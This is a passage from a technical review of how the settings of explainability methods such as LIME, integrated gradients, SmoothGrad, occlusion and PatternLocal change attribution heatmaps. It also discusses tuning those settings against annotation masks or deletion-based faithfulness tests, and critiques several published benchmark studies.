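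The choice of regions affected whether LIME revealed a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes specific to one document type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. When the regions were text boxes, the code scored highest on 15 of the 60 pages. With SLIC regions, the code ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, so someone who looked only at the highest-scoring regions would have missed it.

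They blame the low ranks on SLIC merging the small code with the background. Merging alone doesn't seem enough to explain them, because hiding a superpixel that contains the whole code also hides the code. If SLIC split the code between several superpixels, hiding one might leave enough of the code to recognise, as with the gazelle's horns. Poor estimates may also have contributed. LIME's linear model accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in the classifier's output with SLIC and 56 per cent with text boxes. The comparison also starts from the pages where text boxes succeeded, so it can't show how often SLIC found a code that text boxes missed.

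In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) conclude that explanation quality depends significantly on how a user divides the image and spreads the scores over its pixels, but little on the calculation that turns the model's outputs into scores.

### Speech and text

Speech offers even more choices, because a user can attribute a prediction to the raw sound wave, to a spectrogram or to features that the model computes from the sound. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested all three. They fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 nine times with different seeds to identify a speaker, the speaker's gender or the content of a spoken command. They measured how much the highest-scoring 20 per cent of features overlapped between pairs of models. Random scores would overlap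 by about 20 per cent.

Most combinations of explainer and input type stayed below 60 per cent, and LIME was often barely above chance. The choice of explainer generally mattered more than the choice of input. Averaging the scores within each word afterwards didn't help much. Hiding a whole word at a time helped, but only for spoken commands. A word may still be intelligible with a 10-millisecond gap in it, so a method that hides such short pieces can find little effect anywhere. Averaging those scores doesn't show what would happen if the whole word were missing.

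Each comparison involves two separately trained models, so these figures may reflect differences between the models as well as the explainer's instability. Shen and colleagues assume that models with near-perfect accuracy and almost identical predictions use similar features. That may be wrong for recognising a speaker, because the voice provides clues throughout the recording. Two models could do equally well by relying on different moments, and an accurate explainer would then give different explanations for them.

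The evidence for text is less alarming. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compared four baselines for a transformer that scores how strongly a sentence expresses the pursuit of goals: zeros, the average word embedding, and the embeddings of a padding symbol and a mask symbol. All four gave similar results on two faithfulness tests, though the mask was consistently worst. Changing the number of steps from 50 to 1,000 also made almost no difference on these tests. But the results are averages over many sentences, so they could hide changes in individual explanations, as the averages in *SAM* did. The gap in completeness did shrink as the steps increased, so it is a better check than the faithfulness tests of whether there are enough steps.

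*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) nonetheless recommends the mask symbol as the baseline for a different kind of language model. That model was trained to fill in masked words at every position, so it already uses the mask to represent missing information. RoBERTa, the transformer in the earlier study, was also trained on masked words, but with most of each sentence visible, so a baseline made almost entirely of masks would have been much less like its training inputs. The best baseline may therefore depend on how the model was trained.

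Sensitivity to settings can also help separate strong findings from weak ones. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) compares the words that help a language model predict the next word with those that help predict a reader's or listener's brain activity. The main difference was in how far back the important words lie, and it appeared with both gradient times input and SmoothGrad. A finer pattern, in which importance rose and fell with distance in one small Llama model, disappeared under SmoothGrad. The paper interprets this as a sign that the pattern depended on the particular text rather than on the model's design. The pattern could also have been gradient noise, and more runs with other noise levels would help distinguish these explanations.

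### What sensitivity proves

Bansal and colleagues propose using sensitivity to settings as a measure of an explainer's quality, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes it under consistency. This is reasonable for seeds and sample sizes, but harder to justify for settings that define the question the explanation answers. For example, adding more noise in SmoothGrad covers a wider neighbourhood of the input, and if the model behaves differently over that neighbourhood, an accurate explanation should change, although *SAM* says that the noise level should ideally not change the heatmap.

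Stability doesn't prove that an explanation is right, either. *Unifying VXAI* describes a proposal to adjust settings until the explanations converge and then choose values from the stable range. This works for the number of samples, but for patch width it could lead a user to choose 5, 17 or 29 pixels for the large tennis ball, since all three give the same blank map. For the car and the bicycle caption, the explanations in the widest stable range highlight the body and miss the wheels.

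Bansal and colleagues' concern still applies to settings that define the question an explanation answers, such as patch width or noise level. An explanation can legitimately change with these settings, but leaving them out of a publication is a problem. If users choose them arbitrarily and publish only the heatmap, readers can't tell which question it answers, and another team may fail to reproduce it.

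For an approximation setting, a user should report the number of samples or steps, the number of repeat runs and how much the scores varied between them. If two features' scores differ by less than that variation, the user shouldn't claim that one matters more. Fixing the random seed makes the scores reproducible but not more accurate. The basic form of integrated gradients has no random seed, so the user should report the gap in completeness instead of the variation between runs.

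For a question-defining setting, the user should report the value, the reason for choosing it and what the score means in plain words, such as "the fall in the class score when a grey square 45 pixels wide covers this spot". If the conclusion is supposed to hold more generally, the user should show results for several sensible values and say where they differ. Averaging them into a single map would hide the disagreement. In the $\max$ example, the two occlusion scores average 0.5 for each feature, which doesn't show that either feature alone is enough for the model.

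Some settings call for both kinds of report. A LIME user who changes the segmentation should describe the new regions and recheck that there are enough masked copies, because a number that gave steady scores for 16 rectangles may be far too small for several hundred superpixels.

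## Tuning settings against annotations

Anyone who publishes an occlusion heatmap should be able to explain why the patch was 45 pixels wide and not 30. One possible reason is that heatmaps made with a 45-pixel patch agreed best with a set of reference masks. Engineers use the same procedure to choose a model's settings.

1. Choose which settings to vary and which values to try. Together these make up the search space $\Theta$.
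2. Choose an agreement measure $m$.
3. Run the explainer with each candidate $\theta$ on $n$ annotated tuning examples, and average the agreement.
4. Keep the candidate with the best average:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(A(f, x_i, \theta),\ G_i\big)$$

5. Freeze that candidate, along with every other choice that affects the score, such as the threshold and the treatment of negative values.
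6. Report the agreement on annotated examples that played no part in the earlier steps, next to the agreement of the default settings on the same examples.

If the measure is a distance, such as earth mover's distance, step 4 takes the lowest average instead.

The simplest way to carry out step 3 is a grid search, which tries every combination. This soon takes a lot of compute, since five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. Bayesian search tries fewer. A common version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, starts with some random candidates and sorts them into a better and a worse group. It then tries new candidates that are more like the better group than the worse one, and updates the groups after each trial.

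### Leaks

Luck inflates the winning candidate's score more when there are fewer tuning examples. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and each one's score varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.2. An average over 50 examples then has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.028. The highest of ten such averages lies about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner looks 0.04 better than it is. With 2,000 examples the bias shrinks to 0.007. This calculation assumes the candidates' errors are independent. In practice the candidates all tend to do badly on the same difficult images, which makes the bias smaller.

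Separate test examples remove this bias only if nobody consults them while making choices. A researcher who looks at the test scores and then changes the threshold, or drops an explainer from the comparison, has tuned on the test set.

Test examples can also be too similar to the tuning examples. If a collection contains several scans of each patient, the researcher should put all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split. Synthetic data can have the same problem. In two of the three XAI-TRIS tasks in the next experiment, the shapes occupy the same places in every image, so settings that suit shapes of that size in those places will do just as well on the test images but may not suit other data.

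### How PatternLocal works

The most thorough search of this kind is the one that Gjølbye and colleagues ran for PatternLocal, which is meant to give suppressor variables a score of zero. It applies the pattern formula near a single input. First it fits a linear model around the input, as LIME does, with weights $w$. Then it takes real training examples, gives more weight to those close to the input, and computes the linear model's output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$ for each. The score of feature $j$ is

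$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The subscript $\pi$ means that nearby examples get more weight, and the bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The regularisation setting $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few nearby examples.

The scores depend heavily on the bandwidth when a Gaussian kernel weights the examples. In the two-microphone example, if speech and hum each have a variance of 1, a bandwidth of 10 gives the corner microphone −0.01 times the first microphone's score, which is close to the intended zero. With a bandwidth of 1, it gets −0.5 times the first microphone's score. Among recordings with nearly the same reading on the first microphone, louder speech has to go with quieter hum, so looking only at close neighbours creates a correlation between speech and hum that the full dataset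 doesn't have.

Gjølbye and colleagues derive an exact zero for a similar example with three features. However, they use the covariances of the whole dataset instead of those in the neighbourhood, which is accurate only when the bandwidth is large. A wide neighbourhood also makes the explanation less specific to the particular input. Bandwidth is therefore one of the settings that define the question, and the search could select whichever value gave the closest match to the masks.

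### PatternLocal's search and results

For XAI-TRIS, Gjølbye and colleagues made 40,000 images per dataset and set aside 2,000 for tuning and 2,000 for testing. They ran 200 trials of Bayesian search for each tunable explainer, minimising the average earth mover's distance between the absolute scores and the mask. They repeated the search for every task, noise level and trained model, then scored the best settings on the test images. One search took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores, and improvement levelled off after 100 to 150 trials.

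This design avoids the main data leak. The same images were used to tune the settings and to decide when to stop training the classifier, but the test images were used for neither.

With a simple fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explainers on the task where the label depends on two shapes together and on the task where the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. When the movable shapes were on smooth, correlated backgrounds, PatternLocal still beat the other explainers, but the Sobel and Laplace edge filters matched or beat it.

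Part of the improvement seems to come from handling suppressors. In a separate experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise, which gives the model more background pixels to use as suppressors. The other methods got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. But they also judged by eye that its advantage was largest on independent noise, where there are no suppressors to remove, so something else must help there. One possible explanation is that PatternLocal averages over thousands of training images, which the other methods don't use, and this removes noise from the heatmap.

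The second benchmark uses 128-pixel-wide brain scans with artificial lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues ran PatternLocal and LIME on superpixels and scored every explainer twice, first on the whole heatmap and then only on the parts whose normalised importance exceeded 0.9. The table gives the earth mover's distance and the share of importance outside the lesions; lower is better for both. GradientSHAP averages gradients at points between noisy copies of the input and a set of baselines.

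| Explainer | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
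| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

On whole maps, PatternLocal beat only LIME. The edge filters also came closer to the lesions than PatternLocal did, although they failed in the example scans that Gjølbye and colleagues show. After the cut at 0.9, PatternLocal came closest to the lesions, but integrated gradients and GradientSHAP still put a much larger share of their importance inside them. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

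Gjølbye and colleagues defend the threshold by pointing out that people usually look only at the most important superpixels. That is reasonable, but they present the threshold as a response to the poor first result, and they report no others. Choosing a threshold after seeing the test scores leaks test information into the tuning, and this threshold changed the ranking. They could have avoided this by including the threshold in the search and choosing it on the tuning scans.

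### An unequal search

Gjølbye and colleagues say that they tuned every explainer to make the comparison fair, but the number of tuned settings ranged from none to four. PatternLocal had four: the bandwidth of its initial LIME fit, its own bandwidth, the shape of its kernel and the strength of its regularisation. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP had two each, and LIME had one, its bandwidth. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) and DeepLIFT had none and ran as their library supplies them.

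Counting settings understates the difference. For integrated gradients, the search varied the number of steps from 10 to 200 and the rule for adding them up. Both settings affect only how accurately the integral is approximated, so once there are enough steps, the search has nothing left to improve. The search did not vary the baseline input, which is the setting that could have changed the explanation.

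Integrated gradients might have done much better on the smooth backgrounds with a blurred copy of the image as its baseline. Blurring hardly changes a smooth background, so $x_i - x'_i$ is close to zero there, and the method gives the background almost no importance whatever the model does with it. The sharper shapes keep their scores. Agreement with the mask would probably rise, but subtracting a blurred copy from an image is also a standard way to build an edge filter. A fairer search over settings could therefore have made integrated gradients score higher without making its explanations any more informative about the model.

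The supplement gives further evidence that choices outside the search matter. LIME improved markedly when Gjølbye and colleagues described each image with a small number of components shared across the dataset, and got worse when they used superpixels. PatternLocal worked with all the representations except in the hardest task, movable shapes on correlated noise, where the small set of components hurt it. They also compared tuning for earth mover's distance with tuning for mean squared error, on 8-by-8-pixel images and two types of network. They did not run the tunable explainers with default settings in either comparison, so their experiments can't show how much the 200 trials helped.

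### A benchmark for sound

Bolaños and colleagues tuned a family of explainers for sound, using time stamps as masks. Like LIME, their procedure hides parts of the input and fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs for the altered versions. They hid 100-millisecond segments to make 3,000 altered recordings, replacing the segments with either silence or random noise, and compared linear regression, KernelSHAP and a random forest as surrogates. A random forest averages many decision trees and scores each segment by how much splitting on it improves the trees' predictions.

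They explained three classifiers on five tasks. One classifier detects the word "little" in speech, one counts kick-drum hits in sequences of ten drum sounds, and one recognises speech, music and dogs in general recordings.

Average AUC was well above chance for every combination, and the random forest was the best surrogate in all five tasks. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that linear models can't capture how segments interact. For example, if a dog barks twice and either bark is enough for the classifier, the effect of hiding one depends on whether the other is still audible. A decision tree can represent this, but a linear model can't. The random forest's scores have no sign, a drawback that AUC doesn't penalise, so a user can see that a segment mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the output.

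Hiding segments with noise worked better for the drums, while silence worked better for speech, music and dogs. The last three share a classifier, so Bolaños and colleagues suspect that the best choice depends on the model. This makes sense if silence is a normal input for one model and an unusual one for another. Whatever the reason, a default fill value taken from one audio model may be a poor choice for another.

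For the word "little", the average AUC was close to 1.0 for every combination, so this word can't help anyone choose between them. Bolaños and colleagues take the result as proof that an explainer can match the masks almost perfectly, and as a sign that the model needs the whole word to tell it apart from others. They also suggest that such explanations could mark when words occur, which would save people from annotating them.

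In the other tasks, the masks may cover more than the model uses. The evidence offered that such masks are still good enough for tuning is the drum test, in which shortening the masks raised the scores without changing the ranking. That test covers only six candidates on one model, and its masks err in an unusually convenient way, since the irrelevant part of every kick is at the end. Errors that favour one candidate would be more harmful. For example, if masks tend to be too wide, a setting that spreads importance over neighbouring segments could score best.

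Bolaños and colleagues report results on 44 to 71 recordings per task, and the best combination is the one that scored highest on those recordings. They don't describe a separate set for choosing between combinations. Using the same recordings for both probably inflates the random forest's result only slightly, because it scored highest with three different classifiers. The choice between silence and noise is less reliable where the scores are close.

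For some other settings, they pooled several values instead of selecting one. They hid 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the sound in each altered recording, in stretches of one, three or five segments, and used all nine combinations in equal numbers. This avoids picking a combination that did best by luck, although the resulting explanation mixes the effects of short and long gaps.

Bolaños and colleagues also changed what KernelSHAP computes. It normally requires the surrogate to reproduce the model's output when every segment is hidden. They found that this requirement significantly lowered agreement, so they removed it. Without it, the weights are not guaranteed to be Shapley values. A reader who sees a good score labelled "SHAP" might wrongly credit it to the unmodified method in the library.

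### Default settings against tuned ones

A direct comparison would score an explainer twice on the same unseen examples, once with default settings and once with tuned ones. The closest evidence is from *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022), which tested nine explainers on twelve image classifiers. Five classifiers were trained normally, five had the same designs but were trained adversarially, and two were trained on both ordinary and adversarial images.

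They suspected that published default settings suit the ordinary classifiers that researchers had developed them for. For each classifier, they ran a grid search over the settings of four explainers, using 250 images kept out of the main test. One of the four, Extremal Perturbation, succeeds Meaningful Perturbation and looks for the most important regions of several fixed sizes. RISE builds each of its random masks from a coarse grid, so with fewer cells per side it hides larger areas at once.

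| Explainer and setting | Default | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Five robust classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation, steps | 500 | 500 | 10 for all five |
| RISE, cells per side | 7 | 7 | 3 or 4 |
| RISE, number of masks | 8,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| LIME, superpixels | 50 | 50 | 20 to 50 |
| Extremal Perturbation, region sizes | 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% of the image | same | same for four, different for one |

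There were 48 searches, one for each pairing of four explainers with twelve classifiers. Of the 20 searches on the five robust classifiers, 15 ended with non-default settings, compared with only 7 of the 28 on the other seven classifiers. This supports the suspicion that the defaults suit ordinary models, and it is the best evidence here that someone with an unusual model should check the defaults.

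Some of the changes look like chance, though. For the robust AlexNet, the grid search preferred 4,000 RISE masks to 10,000. More masks only reduce random error, so nothing about the classifier should make 4,000 better. The search had 105 combinations of mask size and number to choose from and only 250 images to judge them by. A safer procedure is to leave approximation settings out of the search and set them as high as the computing budget allows. (The number of steps in Meaningful Perturbation is an exception, for the reasons given earlier.)

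Nourelahi and colleagues don't say which measure they used to choose the best settings in each search, and they report test scores only for the tuned settings. Those scores suggest that tuning mattered less than the choice of explainer. They ran a box test like the one Zhang and colleagues used, and averaged the results over the ordinary and robust classifiers. Grad-CAM, which they didn't tune, was correct on 62 per cent of images, and the plain gradient, which has nothing to tune, was correct on 47 per cent. Tuned LIME was correct on 45 per cent and tuned Meaningful Perturbation on 32 per cent.

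Tuned RISE scored 53 per cent on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 66 per cent on the robust one. Both the classifier and the setting changed, with larger areas hidden for the robust model, so the difference can't be assigned to either.

Automatic tuning of text explainers has the same gap. In *o-MEGA*, Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that searches over explainers and their settings together. They tried it on a model that matches social media posts with fact-checked claims. Five annotators marked the words that justified each match, and the researchers dropped pairs without a majority view, which left 512. The search maximised the average of a faithfulness score and a score for agreement with the annotators.

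| Explainer | Faithfulness | Agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.963 | 0.675 | 0.819 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.967 | 0.627 | 0.797 |
| Gradient | 0.966 | 0.621 | 0.794 |
| LIME | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.781 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.952 | 0.563 | 0.757 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.927 | 0.354 | 0.641 |

The two scores have equal weight, but faithfulness varies by only 0.04 across the eleven explainers tested, while agreement varies by 0.32. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on agreement with the annotators. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, so anyone who combines two measures should first check how widely each one varies.

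Kriš and colleagues say that the tool frees practitioners from relying on default settings, but they didn't compare the tuned settings with the defaults. They also don't describe any separate test pairs, so the scores in the table may be slightly too high. The ranges they searched were narrow. Occlusion windows covered three or five word pieces, and LIME and KernelSHAP used 80 or 90 altered texts. The SHAP library's default is far higher, so KernelSHAP may have done worse with the tuned settings than with the default ones.

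Bayesian search reached the same best score as an exhaustive search in 14 trials instead of 35, and took about a third as long. But the tool's recommendation changed between runs. When it maximised the average of the two scores, even the exhaustive search chose the gradient. When it treated the scores as separate goals, the exhaustive search chose occlusion. Occlusion also had the higher average, so the first exhaustive search should have chosen it too. An exhaustive search can't miss a candidate, so some other part of the set-up must have differed between the two runs.

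### The size of the gain

None of these studies makes the direct comparison, so the gain from tuning is uncertain. It may often be zero for models like those the defaults were made for. Nourelahi and colleagues ran 28 searches on classifiers without purely adversarial training, and in 21 of them the default beat every alternative they tried. A finer grid might have found some improvement in those cases.

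The results for text also suggest that tuning brings small gains, at least within narrow ranges of settings. Kriš and colleagues report three agreement scores for Occlusion, of 0.62, 0.65 and 0.68. If those runs used the same pairs, changing the settings moved the score by about 0.05. Switching from the worst explainer to the best moved it by 0.32.

Bansal and colleagues report much larger figures, but these are for single images. When they changed a setting, the standard deviation of the localization score was typically 0.51 times its average for ordinary classifiers and 0.31 times for robust ones. Much of this variation can average out over a collection, and tuning picks one value for all the images. The figures are closer to an upper limit, which a user could approach only by choosing settings separately for each image, and that would require a mask for every image the user wants explained.

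### Whether comparisons should use tuned settings

The argument for tuning is strongest when a researcher wants to compare methods. An explainer with poor defaults may lose to a worse one with good defaults, and a new explainer has an advantage if its developers tune it to the benchmark but leave the others at their default settings. The results for robust classifiers show that defaults can also favour particular models. Without tuning, a study of whether robust classifiers have better explanations would partly measure how well the library's defaults suit each classifier.

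The argument for defaults is that most people use them. PatternLocal's search used 2,000 annotated images for each combination of task and noise level, and few hospitals or laboratories have nearly that many. A biologist with no masks needs to know how well an explainer works as installed, or with settings tuned on a similar problem, more than how well it works after 200 trials against masks. Bolaños and colleagues transferred settings in this way when they applied the random forest with silence to an emotion classifier that they had trained to rely on coughs.

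Tuning also makes a comparison fair only with respect to the mask. If the mask leaves out suppressor variables, an explainer that correctly highlights them will score lower than its competitors, no matter how long its settings are tuned.

A good comparison would report results both with and without tuning, since they measure different things and reporting both takes little extra work once the masks exist. The search should include the settings that determine what each explainer measures, such as the baseline input for integrated gradients. It should also include the equivalent settings for the edge filters, such as the amount of blurring. If a method wins only after tuning, readers without annotations shouldn't expect the same result. If it wins both times, the choice of settings is unlikely to be the reason.

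## Choosing settings without annotations

Most people who run an explainer have no reference masks. A laboratory with its own microscope images would have to pay experts to outline the important features, and the experts may not know which features are important. Without masks, a user can keep the default settings, raise the approximation settings until the scores stop changing, tune for faithfulness instead of agreement with masks, or report results for a range of settings.

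### Keeping the defaults

Default settings require no tuning, and using them keeps a user from trying twenty settings and publishing the heatmap that looks best. They are also a reasonable choice for ordinary image classifiers, since most of the grid searches that Nourelahi and colleagues ran on such models ended at the default. But defaults don't guarantee that the scores have converged or that the baseline input suits the data. They also vary between libraries and versions, so readers learn little from "default settings" unless the user names the library and version.

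Another option is to borrow settings that someone else tuned on annotated data. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) introduces the Routing Game, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, and tunes it for a vision transformer using 50 outlined ImageNet photographs. The paper then applies the same settings to Pascal VOC, another photograph collection. Mass accuracy there was 0.459, compared with 0.323 for the default settings and 0.413 for the best competing method, even though the competing methods were retuned on Pascal images. So tuned settings can carry over to new data. But the classifier was the same and both collections show everyday objects, so the result gives little evidence about whether tuned settings would carry over to microscope images.

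### Raising samples and steps until the scores settle

If an explainer uses random samples, the user can run it twice with different seeds and compare the scores. More samples will reduce the difference between runs, but by the square-root rule, halving the random error takes four times as many. The user can stop adding samples when the variation between runs is much smaller than the differences they want to interpret.

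For integrated gradients, the user can check the completeness gap instead. A large gap shows that there are too few steps, but a small gap is weaker evidence that there are enough, since errors in different features can cancel.

The gap can also be zero when the explanation misses something important. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, give the example

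$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2, \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad x' = (0, 0)$$

The two features are equal along the straight path from baseline to input, so both gradients are zero and both features score 0. The output is also 0 at both ends, so the gap is zero with any number of steps. Yet setting just one feature to 0, whichever it is, raises the output to 1.

In tests by Cai and colleagues, integrated gradients did well on ResNet-50 but barely better than a random ranking on Swin-T, a transformer. They suspect this kind of cancellation, but also suggest that the output is flat along most of the path, so evenly spaced steps miss the part where it changes. The gap could help distinguish the two explanations, because missing the steep part would leave a gap that more steps would close, while cancellation would leave no gap.

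The same check is useless for standard KernelSHAP, which forces its scores to add up correctly no matter how few samples it uses. Comparing runs with different seeds works better for this method.

None of these checks can show whether a black baseline was a better choice than a blurred one.

### How deletion and insertion tests work

To choose a baseline or patch size without masks, a user needs a measure of faithfulness. The most common is the deletion test.

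1. Rank the features by score and divide them into $K$ equal groups, most important first.
2. Run the model on the intact input and record the class score, $p_0$.
3. Replace the first group with a neutral value, such as grey, and record the new class score, $p_1$.
4. Replace the next group as well, and continue until nothing of the input is left.
5. Compute the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{Area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

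A small area is good because it means the class score fell early. The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the most important groups first, so a large area is good.

Suppose a photograph has four parts, and a classifier's gazelle score starts at 0.1 and increases by 0.5 if the horns are visible, 0.3 if the body is, 0.1 if the grass is, and 0 if the sky is.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
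|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horns, body, grass, sky | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Body, horns, grass, sky | 1.0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.71 |

Both tests favour the first ranking, which is correct for this classifier. They use only the order of the features, so doubling the score of the horns would not change either result.

### The replacement value

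The result of a deletion test can depend entirely on what replaces the deleted features. For example, a model that subtracts one pixel from another, $f = p_1 - p_2$, outputs 0.8 for a bright pixel $p_1 = 0.9$ and a dark pixel $p_2 = 0.1$. If black (0) replaces deleted pixels, deleting the bright pixel lowers the output to −0.1, and deleting the dark one raises it to 0.9. If white (1) replaces them, the effects swap. Ranking the bright pixel first therefore gives a deletion area of 0.15 with black and 0.65 with white, while ranking the dark pixel first gives 0.65 with black and 0.15 with white.

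This limits what tuning for faithfulness can do, because the user still has to decide what "absent" means, in the test instead of the explainer. If a user tunes the fill value of occlusion on this model with a black deletion test, the search will choose black, and with a white test it will choose white.

Cai and colleagues argue that the test should use the explainer's own baseline, since the scores only make sense relative to it. That is sensible for checking a single explanation, but it doesn't help a user choose between two baselines, because the test would be different for each.

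Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how much these choices matter. They ran deletion tests on the gradient, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation with a handwritten-digit classifier. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better.

| Explainer | Noise replaces deleted pixels | Blurring replaces deleted pixels |
|---|---|---|
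| Gradient | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.9 | 24.9 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.2 | 19.3 |

Switching from noise to blurring moved layer-wise relevance propagation from last place to first. Both replacements are common in published work.

They then searched 18 combinations of test settings: three replacements, three group sizes, and whether to normalise the scores first. For each explainer, they looked for the combination that most favoured it over the other two. On a set of small chest X-rays, they found settings that made each of the three win. On ImageNet and a set of clothing pictures, the gradient had the best score in every result they report, so the choice of settings doesn't always decide the winner.

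They also improved the scores of single explainers, for example from 20.2 to 6.8 for the gradient on digits. Part of that change may come from how the score is calculated, because deleting 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 halves the number of steps, and the area seems to be a sum over steps rather than an average. The changes in ranking are better evidence, because each ranking compares the three explainers on the same test.

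Wickstrøm and colleagues describe this as an attack by a dishonest researcher, but an honest researcher who tries only one combination has the same problem without knowing it.

### Unnatural inputs

Deletion also produces images unlike anything in the training data. If a classifier was not trained on photographs with grey holes, its class score may fall because of the holes and not because of what they hide. Insertion has the same problem at the start, when most of the image is blank or blurred.

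One remedy is to train the model on images with features already deleted. A 2019 test called ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the top-ranked features from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the result and measures how far accuracy falls. Many popular explainers did no better in this test than random rankings.

Cai and colleagues trace this partly to negative scores. A feature shared by two classes can score negatively for one because it is stronger evidence for the other. ROAR deletes the highest scores first, so such features stay in the image and the new model learns from them. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features and deleting the rest. To save time and stay closer to the original model, one version retrains only the final classification layer, which they estimate is 100 times faster than full retraining.

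In their small-scale tests, integrated gradients ranked first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient third on all three datasets when they kept the top-ranked features. They take this as support for the test because theory predicts that order. The argument is somewhat circular, since the test is supposed to check whether the theory holds in practice. They also used the same baseline for integrated gradients and for the deleted pixels, which may have given integrated gradients an advantage over the other two methods, which use no baseline.

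One of their comparisons comes close to testing a setting, because expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They measured the area between two accuracy curves, one from keeping the top-ranked features and the other from deleting them, so higher is better. On ResNet-50, expected gradients (20.7) and integrated gradients (21.5) were about equal. On Swin-T, a transformer, expected gradients scored 15.6 and integrated gradients 3.3. A user with a transformer might therefore try several baselines before giving up on integrated gradients.

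Retraining takes computing time and also produces a different model from the one the user wanted to explain. Even if only the last layer has changed, the retrained model may use features that the original did not.

### Tuning for faithfulness

Tuning for faithfulness follows the same procedure as tuning against masks, but uses a deletion or insertion score instead of agreement with the masks. It needs no annotators but requires many model runs. With 96 deletion steps per image, 50 images and ten candidate settings, the test alone takes 48,000 runs.

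In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to produce explanations that score well on ten faithfulness measures. They note that such measures often conflict, but argue that one explanation is best on all of them and can stand in for the missing ground truth. Their proof relies on scores where removing a set of features with a higher total never has a smaller effect than removing a set with a lower total.

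For some models, no feature scores can correctly rank removals by how much they change the output. For $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, removing one feature changes the output by 1, and removing both changes it by 0. The pair's total score should therefore be lower than the score of either feature alone, which is impossible because Guo and colleagues allow only scores between 0 and 1. A user has to decide whether the scores should reflect removing features separately or together.

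### Whether faithfulness and annotations favour the same settings

Users could do without masks if tuning for faithfulness led to the same settings. *Playing the Network Backward* tests this by tuning each explainer twice on the same 50 photographs, once for agreement with object masks and once for faithfulness, then comparing both choices on 565 other photographs. In the table, the first number in each pair is mass accuracy (higher is better), and the second is the deletion area over the first fifth of the curve (lower is better).

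| Explainer and model | Tuned for agreement | Tuned for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, vision transformer | 20% noise: 0.517, 7.02 | same setting |
| SmoothGrad, VGG-16 | 10% noise: 0.533, 9.24 | same setting |
| SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | 15% noise: 0.549, 5.17 | 10% noise: 0.544, 5.19 |
| Integrated gradients, vision transformer | 100 steps: 0.458, 7.93 | same setting |
| Integrated gradients, VGG-16 | 20 steps: 0.550, 11.89 | same setting |
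| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 100 steps: 0.510, 5.83 | 50 steps: 0.507, 5.82 |
| Routing Game, vision transformer | 0.711, 7.48 | 0.549, 6.78 |

For SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, it made almost no difference which measure guided the search, but the search covered few settings. For SmoothGrad, it included only three noise levels, all within the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended. For integrated gradients, it varied only the number of steps and always used a black baseline, so the results don't show whether the two measures would lead to the same choice of baseline. The selection of 20 steps over 300 on VGG-16 is probably due to chance.

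The search for the Routing Game covered 672 combinations, and the two measures led to quite different settings. With default settings, the method had a mass accuracy of 0.509 and a deletion area of 6.97. Tuning for faithfulness improved both numbers. Tuning for agreement raised mass accuracy much more, but made the deletion area worse than the default.

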